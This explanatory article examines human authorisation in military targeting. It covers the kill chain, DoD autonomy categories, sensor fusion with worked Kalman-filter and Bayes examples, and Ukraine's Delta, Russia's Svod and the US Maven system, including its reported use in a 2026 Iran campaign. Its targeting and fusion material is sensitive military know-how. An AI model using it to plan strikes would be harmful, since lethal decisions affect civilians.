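# Human authorisation in military targeting, early warning and data fusion

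## From sensor to strike: the steps and the points where a person decides

Military human authorisation is permission for an attack from a person with the proper authority. Software now does much of the work before and after that permission is given. It merges reports from radars, satellites and drones, warns of incoming attacks and proposes targets. Some weapons also select what to hit after launch. In most of these arrangements a person still decides something, but systems differ greatly in what that person decides, on what evidence and how quickly. These differences are easy to miss because people describe all the systems with the same few phrases.

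These steps take place within command and control, which consists of the people, procedures and systems that commanders use to direct forces and receive information. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), a set of one-page summaries of current doctrine, puts the commander at the centre of command and control and lists a method for delegating authority as one of its parts. Through delegation, the person who approves a strike may be several levels below the commander who first held the right to order it.

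### The kill chain, with one launcher

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. American doctrine has six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The first four go back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would soon be possible to find, track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Allied forces use nearly the same chain. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), describes a chain with an extra "exploit" step before the assessment.

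Suppose a surveillance drone films a long truck under some trees, and the truck may be a missile launcher. This is the find step in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021, still current in April 2026). It produces only a potential target, which somebody nominates for a closer look. By then, commanders have already decided the priorities and the collection plan that sent the drone there.

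In the fix step, staff turn more sensors on the truck to establish what it is and exactly where it stands. In this step, data fusion combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is where. Someone has to decide whether the truck justifies pulling sensors off other tasks, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. Identification has up to three levels. Staff establish whether the vehicle is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type it is, and then, where they can, infer what its crew intends to do from clues such as the vehicle's movement relative to friendly forces.

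The launcher starts to drive off, so the sensors have to track it. A track is the running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity. If the track breaks, for example because the truck enters a tunnel and two trucks come out, the staff may have to go back to the fix step, or even the find step.

People make most of the decisions in the fourth step, which doctrine confusingly calls "target". Staff choose the effect they want and match an aircraft or missile to it. They estimate the harm to civilians and check the strike against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, the directives on when and how forces may fight. Then they obtain approval. This step can be the longest of the six. To engage, they confirm that the launcher is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. Afterwards, staff use sensors to examine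 what is left and recommend whether to strike again.

The steps can overlap. If the drone carries its own missile, its crew may find and fix the launcher almost at once, then strike it without a lengthy round of coordination and approval.

The time available depends mostly on when planners learn of the launcher. If they know of it early enough, it goes into the daily order that schedules air missions, which usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Doctrine calls this deliberate targeting. If the launcher appears after the order has gone out, the same work becomes dynamic targeting and may have to be done in minutes. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that shortening the decision raises the risk of hitting friendly troops or civilians, because staff have less time to coordinate. A commander may accept more of that risk when the threat is grave enough.

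Who holds engagement authority, the right of a named person or post to order a strike, depends on the target. For a planned mission, the joint force commander approves the target, and the air commander then passes engagement authority to the crew that flies it. For a launcher that appears without notice, doctrine favours giving the authority to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the weapon's operator. The holder could be the chief of the operations floor. For certain sensitive targets, the authority sits above the joint force commander. The operations centre can also give an aircrew the authority along with criteria to meet before releasing a weapon, so that one person sets the conditions and another judges whether they are met.

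### Fused data, warnings and target nominations

Three different machine outputs can concern the same launcher, and the term "military AI" tends to obscure the differences between them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues for dropping the term "AI" as far as possible, because an objection to one type of system often does not apply to another. It distinguishes between software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, and autonomous weapons.

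Fusion produces tracks, which together make up the common operational picture, the shared map of friendly, enemy and civilian positions. Commanders, staffs and crews at many posts use this picture and exchange its data over common links. A track does not include a recommendation to shoot. If fusion misidentifies a bus as a launcher, the error reaches everyone who relies on the picture.

A warning is a report that an attack has begun or is about to begin. It goes to the people who must respond in time: air-defence crews and the troops in the missile's path in a conventional attack, or national leaders if the attack may be nuclear. In the United States, a warning of a possible nuclear attack has to reach the President, because only the President can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The typical failure of a warning system is the false alarm, a report of a threat that does not exist.

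False warnings and mistaken strikes can both lead to escalation, which is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. A side can escalate without intending to or noticing. If the launcher is just inside a neighbouring country, that country may treat the strike as the start of a war, even if the attacker considers it routine.

Target selection is a narrower step, in which a person or a system picks out a particular object or group for attack. The proposal often comes from a decision-support system, which is software that suggests targets, weapons or plans but cannot itself release a weapon. Its output goes to staff and then to the holder of engagement authority. A selection can be wrong even when the picture is right, for instance if the launcher is a burnt-out wreck or stands beside a clinic.

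One product may do more than one of these jobs, which helps explain the confusion. Wood and colleagues note that Palantir, an American software company, advertises a platform called MetaConstellation that merges sensor feeds and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Whoever receives an alert still has to know whether it means "something is there", "something is coming" or "strike this".

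### Three categories of weapon, and the loop

In the steps described so far, a person chooses the launcher, with or without help from software. Some weapons make that choice themselves, and the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons into three categories on this basis.

A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software can acquire, track and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The Directive treats supervised autonomous weapons as a subset of these, designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement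 "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The Department of Defense defines a "specific target group" as a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and expressly excludes a general class or type, such as a model of tank. An operator who picks out the three launchers on the screen and fires missiles at them is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead sends a munition to search the valley for launchers of that model, the munition selects the targets.

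The Directive does not use popular phrases such as "human in the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches them to the categories as follows.

| Category | Loop phrase | Who selects the target | The launcher example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | The operator | The operator marks this launcher and a missile homes in on it |
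| Supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | The weapon, while an operator watches and can stop it | A munition finds a launcher and attacks unless the operator calls it off |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Human out of the loop | The weapon | A munition searches the valley and attacks any launcher it recognises |

These phrases suggest that a crew "in the loop" has more control than an operator "on the loop", but the operator can stop an attack without having chosen the target, while the crew may be unable to stop one it started. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on their target after launch with no further guidance. The crew is "in the loop" because it chose the target, and it relies on tactics to make it likely that only that target will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on. If a school bus pulls up beside the target, the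 crew may have no way to stop the missile.

A change of standing orders can move the same machine from one category to another, and nobody watching from outside would see the difference. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a drone from the American firm Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The firm has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each target, which would put the human "in" the loop.

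The definitions may change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive. Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the new text restricted operators' judgement. No revised text appears to be public.

### Four questions about an authorisation

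A category records who selects the target. To know what a person's approval amounts to, one has to ask four things about it:

- Who authorises the strike?
- What does the authorisation cover: one target, or a class of targets in a stated area and period?
- How much time does the person have?
- Can anyone withdraw the authorisation once they have given it?

The same launcher could be targeted under four arrangements. In the first, planners have known for a week that it is in a particular shed. A senior commander approves the strike on that shed after days of review, and headquarters can recall the aircraft until it releases its bomb.

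In the second case, software flags the launcher while it is moving, and a duty officer has a few minutes to accept or reject it as a target. The officer's approval covers one vehicle and becomes final when a fire-and-forget missile is launched. Formally, this is still an operator selecting a target. The Directive's definition sets no minimum for how long the operator looks or how much evidence they see, although other passages require training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

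In the third arrangement, called pre-authorisation, a commander gives permission in advance to strike any target of a stated kind in a stated area and period. For example, a commander might permit munitions to attack any launcher of one model inside one valley until dusk. The commander may have considered this decision at length, but nobody looks at the individual vehicle before a munition strikes it. The commander can withdraw the permission early only if the munitions still have a radio link.

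In the fourth, the launcher has already fired, and a defensive battery in automatic mode engages the incoming missile while its operator watches. The operator decided earlier to switch on automatic mode and can now only veto the engagement, at most until the missile's flight ends.

"A human decides" is true of all four cases. In the first, the human judges a known object with time to consider it, while in the third, the human judges a category of objects without seeing any of them. Anyone who hears the phrase from an official or a manufacturer learns very little from it without the four answers.

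The answers also affect one another. Just Security gives an example in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear under the Directive whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If the swarm then strikes unlawfully, it is also uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The authorisation was specific when the commander gave it, but once the tanks scattered it became close to permission to attack any tank in the area. The commander can decide again if there is a working radio link; otherwise the drones' software determines whether they attack.

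American policy allows all of these arrangements, though the munitions in the third would normally need special approval from senior officials. The Directive's general standard is that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A 2018 government paper called "appropriate" a deliberately flexible term, since the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. There is a good case for that flexibility, because a rule strict enough for the launcher in the shed would leave a battery crew defenceless against the missile in the air. But "appropriate" has no agreed definition, so outsiders have no fixed test for whether a commander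 is too little involved.

The Directive applies to weapon systems and excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. On a plain reading, it does not cover a decision-support system that only nominates launchers for a person to approve, however many it nominates in an hour.

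## How sensor data are fused into one picture

Anyone who nominates the launcher as a target or approves a strike on it usually starts from a symbol that fusion software has put on a map. Most fusion systems convert reports to one time and one set of coordinates, determine which reports concern the same object, update the estimate of where that object is, and weigh the evidence of what it is.

### From separate reports to a track

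Position reports come in different forms. A drone's camera gives a direction and distance from the drone, while a soldier may read a grid reference off a phone. Software has to convert both to the same coordinates and the same moment, and small errors in direction or timing shift a target's position on the map. If the drone's compass is wrong by one degree, a truck five kilometres away appears nearly 90 metres from its true position. If the truck is moving at 10 metres per second and the report is ten seconds old, the delay alone puts its plotted position 100 metres out.

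The next step, association, is to decide which reports concern the same object. Suppose the launcher is driving down a straight road and the system predicts that it will be at the 1,100-metre mark, with a typical error of 20 metres. A radar with a typical error of 10 metres reports a vehicle at 1,150 metres. The combined error is about 22 metres (the square root of 20² + 10²). If the system accepts any report within three times that error, here 67 metres, it treats this vehicle as the launcher. Now suppose the radar also reports a second vehicle at 1,040 metres, which is also within the limit. A simple system takes the report nearer to its prediction, while a more elaborate one keeps both possibilities until later reports rule one out. If the launcher braked and is actually the vehicle at 1,040 metres, the simple system assigns the launcher's track and label to the wrong vehicle.

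Once the software has matched a report to a track, it updates the track. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. It alternates between two steps.

In the predict step, the filter moves the last estimate forward at the object's estimated speed. The launcher was at 1,000 metres ten seconds ago and was doing 10 metres per second, so the prediction is 1,100 metres. The filter also increases the uncertainty, because the driver may have braked or sped up. In the correct step, it moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement:

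new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(z − x̂⁻)

Here x̂⁻ is the prediction, z is the measurement, and K is the gain, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction toward the measurement. For a position along a road, K = P / (P + R), where P and R are the variances (typical error squared) of the prediction and the sensor measurement. In the example P is 400 and R is 100, so K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 1,100 + 0.8 × 50 = 1,140 metres. The new variance is (1 − K) × P, or 80, for a typical error of about 9 metres. Real trackers estimate position and velocity in several dimensions at once, using matrices in place of these single numbers.

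The new variance depends on P and R, not on the measured value. If the 1,150-metre report came from another truck, it would reduce the variance just as much as if it had come from the launcher.

### Weighing what the object is

Once a vehicle has been located, fusion systems commonly use Bayes' rule to work out what it is. The rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. Suppose that 5% of the large vehicles in the area are launchers, and that each of two sensors reports "launcher" for 90% of real launchers and, wrongly, for 10% of other vehicles.

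Out of 1,000 vehicles, 50 are launchers and 950 are not. The first sensor flags 45 of the launchers and 95 of the other vehicles. A flagged vehicle therefore has a 45 in 140 chance of being a launcher, or 32%. Most flags are wrong even though the sensor is right nine times in ten, because other vehicles so outnumber launchers. (The effect is far stronger in nuclear warning, where real attacks are much rarer.)

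The rule is easier to apply repeatedly in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this report from a launcher ÷ chance of it from another vehicle)

The starting odds are 1 to 19, and each report multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, which is 9. The odds become 9 to 19 after one report, a probability of 32%, and 81 to 19 after two, a probability of 81%.

The second multiplication is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent. If the second report repeats the first, it adds no evidence and the correct figure is still 32%. Software that counts the copy as a new sighting will show 81%, or 97% if the same report arrives a third time.

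In many real cases, the second sensor is only partly independent of the first. Two drones may film a truck from different angles but run the same recognition model, so a tarpaulin may cause the same error in both. If the second sensor repeats the first sensor's result half the time and produces an independent result the other half, two reports of "launcher" justify a probability of 45%, so the partial overlap removes most of the benefit of the second sensor.

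### One sighting counted twice

Sharing data over a network makes it likely that one report will be counted as several, and each new link adds another route by which an old report can return. Suppose a drone crew reports a launcher to its brigade, which adds the sighting to its own track and passes the track to the division. The division has also received the crew's original report over another link, so it has two reports from one camera. If the division then sends its track back down, the brigade may mistake it for independent confirmation.

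Double counting affects position estimates in the same way. If the radar report at 1,150 metres reaches the Kalman filter twice, the typical error it calculates falls from about 9 metres to 7, even though there is no new measurement.

To avoid counting the same data twice, engineers can give every report a unique number and attach to each track the numbers of the reports used to form it. Link 16, a NATO data link, makes one unit at a time responsible for reporting a given track. When nobody knows how much two estimates overlap, a cautious formula called covariance intersection combines them without assuming they are independent, but it discards some real information.

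These remedies depend on knowing where a report came from, and that information is often lost when the report is passed on by phone or retyped. Retyping is common in American operations centres, according to *Defense Command and Control* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Analysts receive data from several systems on several displays and enter them by hand into yet another system, a routine known as "swivel chair" analysis. Classification can also hide a report's origin, because agencies use it partly to protect their sources. An officer may therefore receive two tracks without being allowed to know that both came from the same satellite.

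### Other ways the picture goes wrong

Some records are old. A tracker increases its uncertainty about a moving object while no sensor observes it, but a record of a building typed in three years ago may look as certain as it did on the first day. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, never deletes data, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Keeping old data is useful if users check the dates. One Ukrainian officer could click on the marker for a Russian howitzer and see when troops first spotted it and how often they had attacked it.

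Civilians are often missing from the fused picture. An area with no civilian markers may have no civilians in it, or nobody may have looked for them. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets among the objects in its training images for target recognition, but the list includes no buses or ambulances. A school can also be marked as something else. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says the girls' school hit in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 was reportedly on a US target list.

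An enemy can also feed false data into the system using decoys, fake position signals or hacked software. In early 2025 a doctored version of AlpineQuest, a hiking app that Russian troops used as a battlefield map, sent out their locations and files, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. That attack stole data, but an attacker with the same access might instead move the markers on the map.

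The symbol on the screen can also hide how uncertain the data are. The same red diamond can represent an estimate of 32% or 81%, and a position accurate to 9 metres or to 90. The software may still store these numbers, but an officer with a screen full of diamonds has to look them up.

### Delta

Delta began in the mid-2010s as a digital map that a volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, made for soldiers in eastern Ukraine. The defence ministry took it over in 2023 and by August 2025 had extended it to all levels of the armed forces. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* lists Delta's inputs as drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Centres in eight cities along the front combine the data. Infantry can open the map on a phone and generals can open it at headquarters, but each user sees only what their access level permits.

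According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, troops in mid-2026 were adding more than 8 million objects to the map every month, about three a second, and the system carried over 75,000 video streams a day. In late 2024 CSIS reported a flow of 600,000 enemy objects a month. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, but both are too large for any staff to review entry by entry.

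Software called Avengers searches live video for enemy forces. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front, describes it in use. Green frames marked Russian equipment, blue frames marked Ukrainian forces, and orange frames appeared where friend and foe were hard to tell apart. A frame turned red around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates, and a diamond appeared on the map of every nearby unit. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. When the first one missed, the officer sent footage of the attempt and the point of impact to the drone crews of two more units.

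So in this case the machine's detections passed through a person before reaching the shared map. It is harder to say how much that person can rely on a coloured frame. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the software detects 70% of enemy targets, but the chance that a flagged object is a target also depends on the false-alarm rate and on how common targets are among the objects examined. If 5% of those objects are targets, and the software flags 70% of the targets and 10% of everything else, a flagged object has a 27% chance of being a target. If the false-alarm rate is 1% instead, the chance rises to 79%.

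Delta has a formal check after the strike. Troops upload video of their hits, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, verify the results (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*). The tally for October 2026 was 257,264 drone hits. The ministry rewards units for confirmed hits, so it has a good reason to check them. Neither Averre nor the ministry describes a comparable check on the sightings that lead to the strikes.

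Each object on Delta's map comes with a classification, an image and details of its source, so a user can check it by contacting the person who reported it. This preserves provenance better than most arrangements do. But Delta also exchanges data with Kropyva, a separate program popular with artillery units, and the two are not fully integrated. A sighting that a gun crew reports in one system could plausibly come back through the other and look like a new sighting.

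Delta's foreign connections are also growing. It has exchanged data with Polish artillery software and over Link 16. In November 2026 Germany became the first country to receive access to Delta, but without Ukraine's combat data (Heins, 2026, *Germany first country to receive access to Ukraine's Delta combat system*). The German army will therefore have to supply the map's data itself.

### Svod and Glaz/Groza

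Russia spent about two decades trying to build one automated command system for all its forces. An earlier tactical version reached production by 2018, but field reports described unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that Russia was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.

Svod, which Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced in August 2025, is Russia's new attempt at a shared picture. It is meant to give everyone from platoon to formation the same satellite images, maps, weather reports and information on the air and ground situation, according to www1.ru (2025). NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence judges in *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration* that Svod's automation mainly filters data and ranks targets. The centre also expects jamming, hacking and the loss of satellite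 navigation to degrade Svod if it depends on central servers or heavy data traffic.

How widely Russian troops use Svod is unclear. On 24 November 2026, Life.ru's *Систему «СВОД» внедрили во все группировки российских войск* (2026) quoted a deputy defence minister as saying that all six Russian force groupings in the war had been using its tools since September. The same day, RIA Novosti's *В зоне СВО испытали цифровую систему взаимодействия и осведомленности* (2026) reported only that the six groupings had tested it. The claim of testing is safer to believe, since even very limited use would make either claim look true from Moscow.

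The evidence is better for Glaz/Groza, a pair of programs by unknown developers that had become fairly common in Russian drone and artillery units by August 2025. CSIS describes how they are used. A drone operator using Glaz puts the crosshair on a target and clicks once. Glaz works out the coordinates from the drone's telemetry and sends them to a teammate's tablet, where Groza puts the target on a map and calculates the range, direction and elevation for the guns. A fire direction officer passes these to the crew. When the first shell lands, the operator clicks on the impact point and Groza corrects the aim. The process used to take hours and now takes minutes.

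When a drone spots targets for artillery, very little data is fused. One camera supplies the target's position and one operator identifies it, so there may be no second report to count twice or to contradict the first. If false satellite signals cause the drone to miscalculate its own position, the target's coordinates will be wrong too. The operator can correct the aim after seeing where the shell falls, but this doesn't correct a mistake about what the target is.

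### CJADC2 and China's counterpart

The Pentagon has pursued a much broader aim since 2019, which it has called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) since 2023. CJADC2 is a concept for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and with allies, and it has no single core system. The early slogan was to link every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

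GAO's April 2025 audit found that the Pentagon still had no framework for deciding which investments served the concept or for measuring progress. The regional and specialist commands were building their own systems, and officials at several could not explain how their work contributed. Units that had run successful experiments had not shared the lessons widely. Nobody GAO spoke to knew of an office working on excessive classification, which was causing some of the longest delays in sharing data. Allies such as Australia and Japan cannot join the same network until they have a data-sharing agreement with each other, even if each already has one with the United States.

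The audit also recorded gains. Central Command reported that tools from one experiment had let it identify and act on ten times as many targets a day. A targeting team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and officials thought that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. At that rate, the team would process a target about every 17 seconds, day and night, relying each time on the picture being accurate.

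The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations in full and the third in part, but GAO still listed all three as open in July 2026. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon had by then asked for more than $2 billion in fiscal 2027 for CJADC2, its joint command-and-control programme, up from about $240 million the year before. The money was meant to move the programme beyond what officials called "fragmented deployments". In March 2026 the Pentagon also made the Maven Smart System, its main targeting platform, in effect the backbone of CJADC2, but CSIS objects that the services are still building their own versions on top of it or beside it.

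A later audit, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), covers only the Army's share of the work. The Army wants to equip 11 divisions and four corps with a new battlefield network by the end of fiscal 2032. In August 2026 the network's common operational picture was still in development, and the Army had no detailed schedule for when each unit would receive it and no estimate of its lifetime cost.

Much less is public about China. The U.S. Department of Defense's annual reports on the Chinese military describe an Integrated Command Platform that lets the services communicate in joint operations. They also describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which networks using big data and AI find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct strikes at them. The reports are evidence of China's intent and of some equipment. China has not fought a war with these systems, so outsiders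 have no record comparable to Ukraine's for judging how well the systems fuse data or what their operators check.

### Who answers for the picture

People shape the picture at many points. Analysts using Maven review the labels that AI puts on images, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. Delta's users log sightings, filter what the map displays and set alerts for particular zones or types of object. In any tracking system, someone may have to decide whether two symbols represent the same vehicle and, if so, merge them. Engineers or staff also choose, well in advance, how close a report must be to a track to be added to it and how much evidence is needed to change an object's label from "unknown" to "hostile".

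Each of these choices can decide whether a strike happens. If an operator wrongly merges the tracks of a bus and a launcher, the display can show a single launcher that appears to have more evidence behind it than it does. A filter that hides old sightings may also hide a note that the launcher is a wreck.

None of them counts as an authorisation, however. For a strike, someone holds engagement authority. Staff are responsible for maintaining the picture and may correct it all day, but normally nobody formally approves it before others rely on it. Such approval would be hard to time because the picture changes every few seconds.

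The person who approves the strike can still check the evidence behind the symbol by opening the image or calling whoever reported it, but there is less time to do so than before. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that in one Ukrainian unit, at least 20 minutes used to pass between the report of an enemy position and the first artillery rounds, compared with three to five minutes now.

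CSIS proposes that American policy on autonomous weapons cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. It is unclear whether putting a false launcher on the map would count as such an action.

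## US target selection with the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the main American software for finding and choosing targets. It shows fused data, labelled images, target lists and available weapons on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 so that software could search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. People use "Maven" to mean the recognition models that label objects in images, the Smart System in which staff act on those labels, or the language models available in it from late 2024.

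US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version of Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the user base doubles every six months, which would bring it to about 80,000 by May 2026. Every American combatant command uses the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

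NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Palantir says neither it nor the US government could switch that version off (Seyfferth, *Palantir versichert Europa*, 2026). Germany nevertheless left Palantir off the shortlist for its own military AI platform (International Business Times, *Germany Leaves Palantir Off Military AI Shortlist. Europe Looks For Alternatives*, 2026). European officials concede that home-grown software may not yet match Maven.

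### One launcher, from detection to assessment

Suppose a drone films the launcher under the trees, and nobody has planned a strike on it. A computer-vision model, software trained on labelled pictures to recognise objects, processes the video and draws a yellow box around the launcher on an analyst's screen.

Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects overall and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026. If those figures are shares of real objects recognised, the software would miss 40 of every 100 launchers on average and more than 70 in bad weather, while analysts would miss 16. The data don't include the false-alarm rate. They are also at least two years old, and the models have changed since.

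An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. CSIS describes this check as quick and straightforward, and concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Its evidence covers speed and staffing, but not how many wrong labels analysts catch.

Next, somebody nominates the launcher as a target, a step that either an analyst or the software can start. Before the 2026 war with Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report. Ranking matters because staff who are short of time will tend to start at the top of the list.

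For weapon pairing, Maven shows which aircraft and missiles could reach the launcher and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven had replaced eight or nine separate systems. A founder of Project Maven recalled that analysts had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

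Legal advisers review the proposed strike, and other staff estimate the harm to civilians. Maven can show any information about nearby civilians on the same map. A commander, usually a three-star officer, then approves or rejects the target, but somebody more junior may decide on a launcher that is about to move. The user can send the strike order from the same screen. Maven remains a decision-support system because a person has to give that order.

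According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the user can watch the result of a strike in Maven, and the software can read damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. If a report wrongly records a launcher as intact, the launcher can return to the list, and a second strike can hit people who have come to help the wounded.

### Targets planned in advance

A building that has stood in the same place for years reaches the commander by another route. American forces plan such strikes through the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases:

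1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance on targets.
2. Staff develop targets, check them and put them in order of priority.
3. Staff work out which weapons could produce the desired effect, and at what risk to civilians.
4. The commander approves targets and assigns forces to them.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results, which feed into the next round.

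The kill chain takes place inside the fifth phase. For a building, staff can complete the second phase years before a war.

Much of the second phase consists of keeping records. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential targets, each with its own number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old.

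Staff have several chances to catch an outdated entry. One is target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. American doctrine treats vetting as optional, but a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it before the first day of a new campaign. Former officials told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that reviewers also look at targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

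That comparison happens only if someone is already suspicious. Albergotti's sources say the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and much less to recheck buildings it has already identified. The main danger with the launcher is that a model mislabels a new image and an analyst hurriedly agrees. The image of the building may never go through a recognition model, and the commander may be relying on a label that an analyst typed in ten years earlier.

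### What language models add

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and write in ordinary language. Palantir's tools let Maven's users question documents they have uploaded, set up assistants with access to military data, and build new functions without writing code. One tool helps staff work through the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which can take a long time.

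A former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, said that these models could also search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help analysts develop possible courses of action. In the launcher's case, an officer might ask where similar trucks have parked in the past month and receive a paragraph in reply. That paragraph is harder to check than a yellow box around a truck, because someone has to read the original reports to find out what it omitted, whereas the officer can compare the box directly with the truck inside it.

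An anonymous official at the agency estimated the gain in targeting speed at fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Both estimates come from this one official and cover only speed.

Accounts differ on what Claude, the Anthropic model inside Maven, did in the Iran campaign. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) reports that Claude is an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not directly recommend targets. The New York Times (2026) also reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. These narrower accounts are more plausible, because Maven fused data and assessed strikes before it had a language model. Still, an officer may treat a "point of interest" much like a suggested target.

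The public record does not show how often text from a language model went into a target's file, whether reviewers could tell that a machine had written it, or how often it was wrong. It is also unclear which model Maven currently uses. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them Maven would use.

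### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that only this scale and pace were new, since several countries' armed forces already used AI in targeting.

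By 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, so the pace after 11 March fell to roughly 290 a day. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reported that his forces had "mostly exhausted" the target list, according to Axios's sources cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iran was still striking American forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

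A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and a small staff might have to check them. The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency is that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, used it to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 Iraq war. The corps's cell had about 20 staff, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000.

If 20 people had handled all 1,000 targets without sleeping, they would have had at most 29 staff-minutes for each (20 × 86 seconds). With 12-hour shifts, ten people would have been on duty at a time, leaving 14 staff-minutes per target. That time would have had to cover the label, the coordinates, the weapon, the legal review, the estimate of civilian harm and the approval. A cell of 2,000 on the same shifts would have had 24 staff-hours per target.

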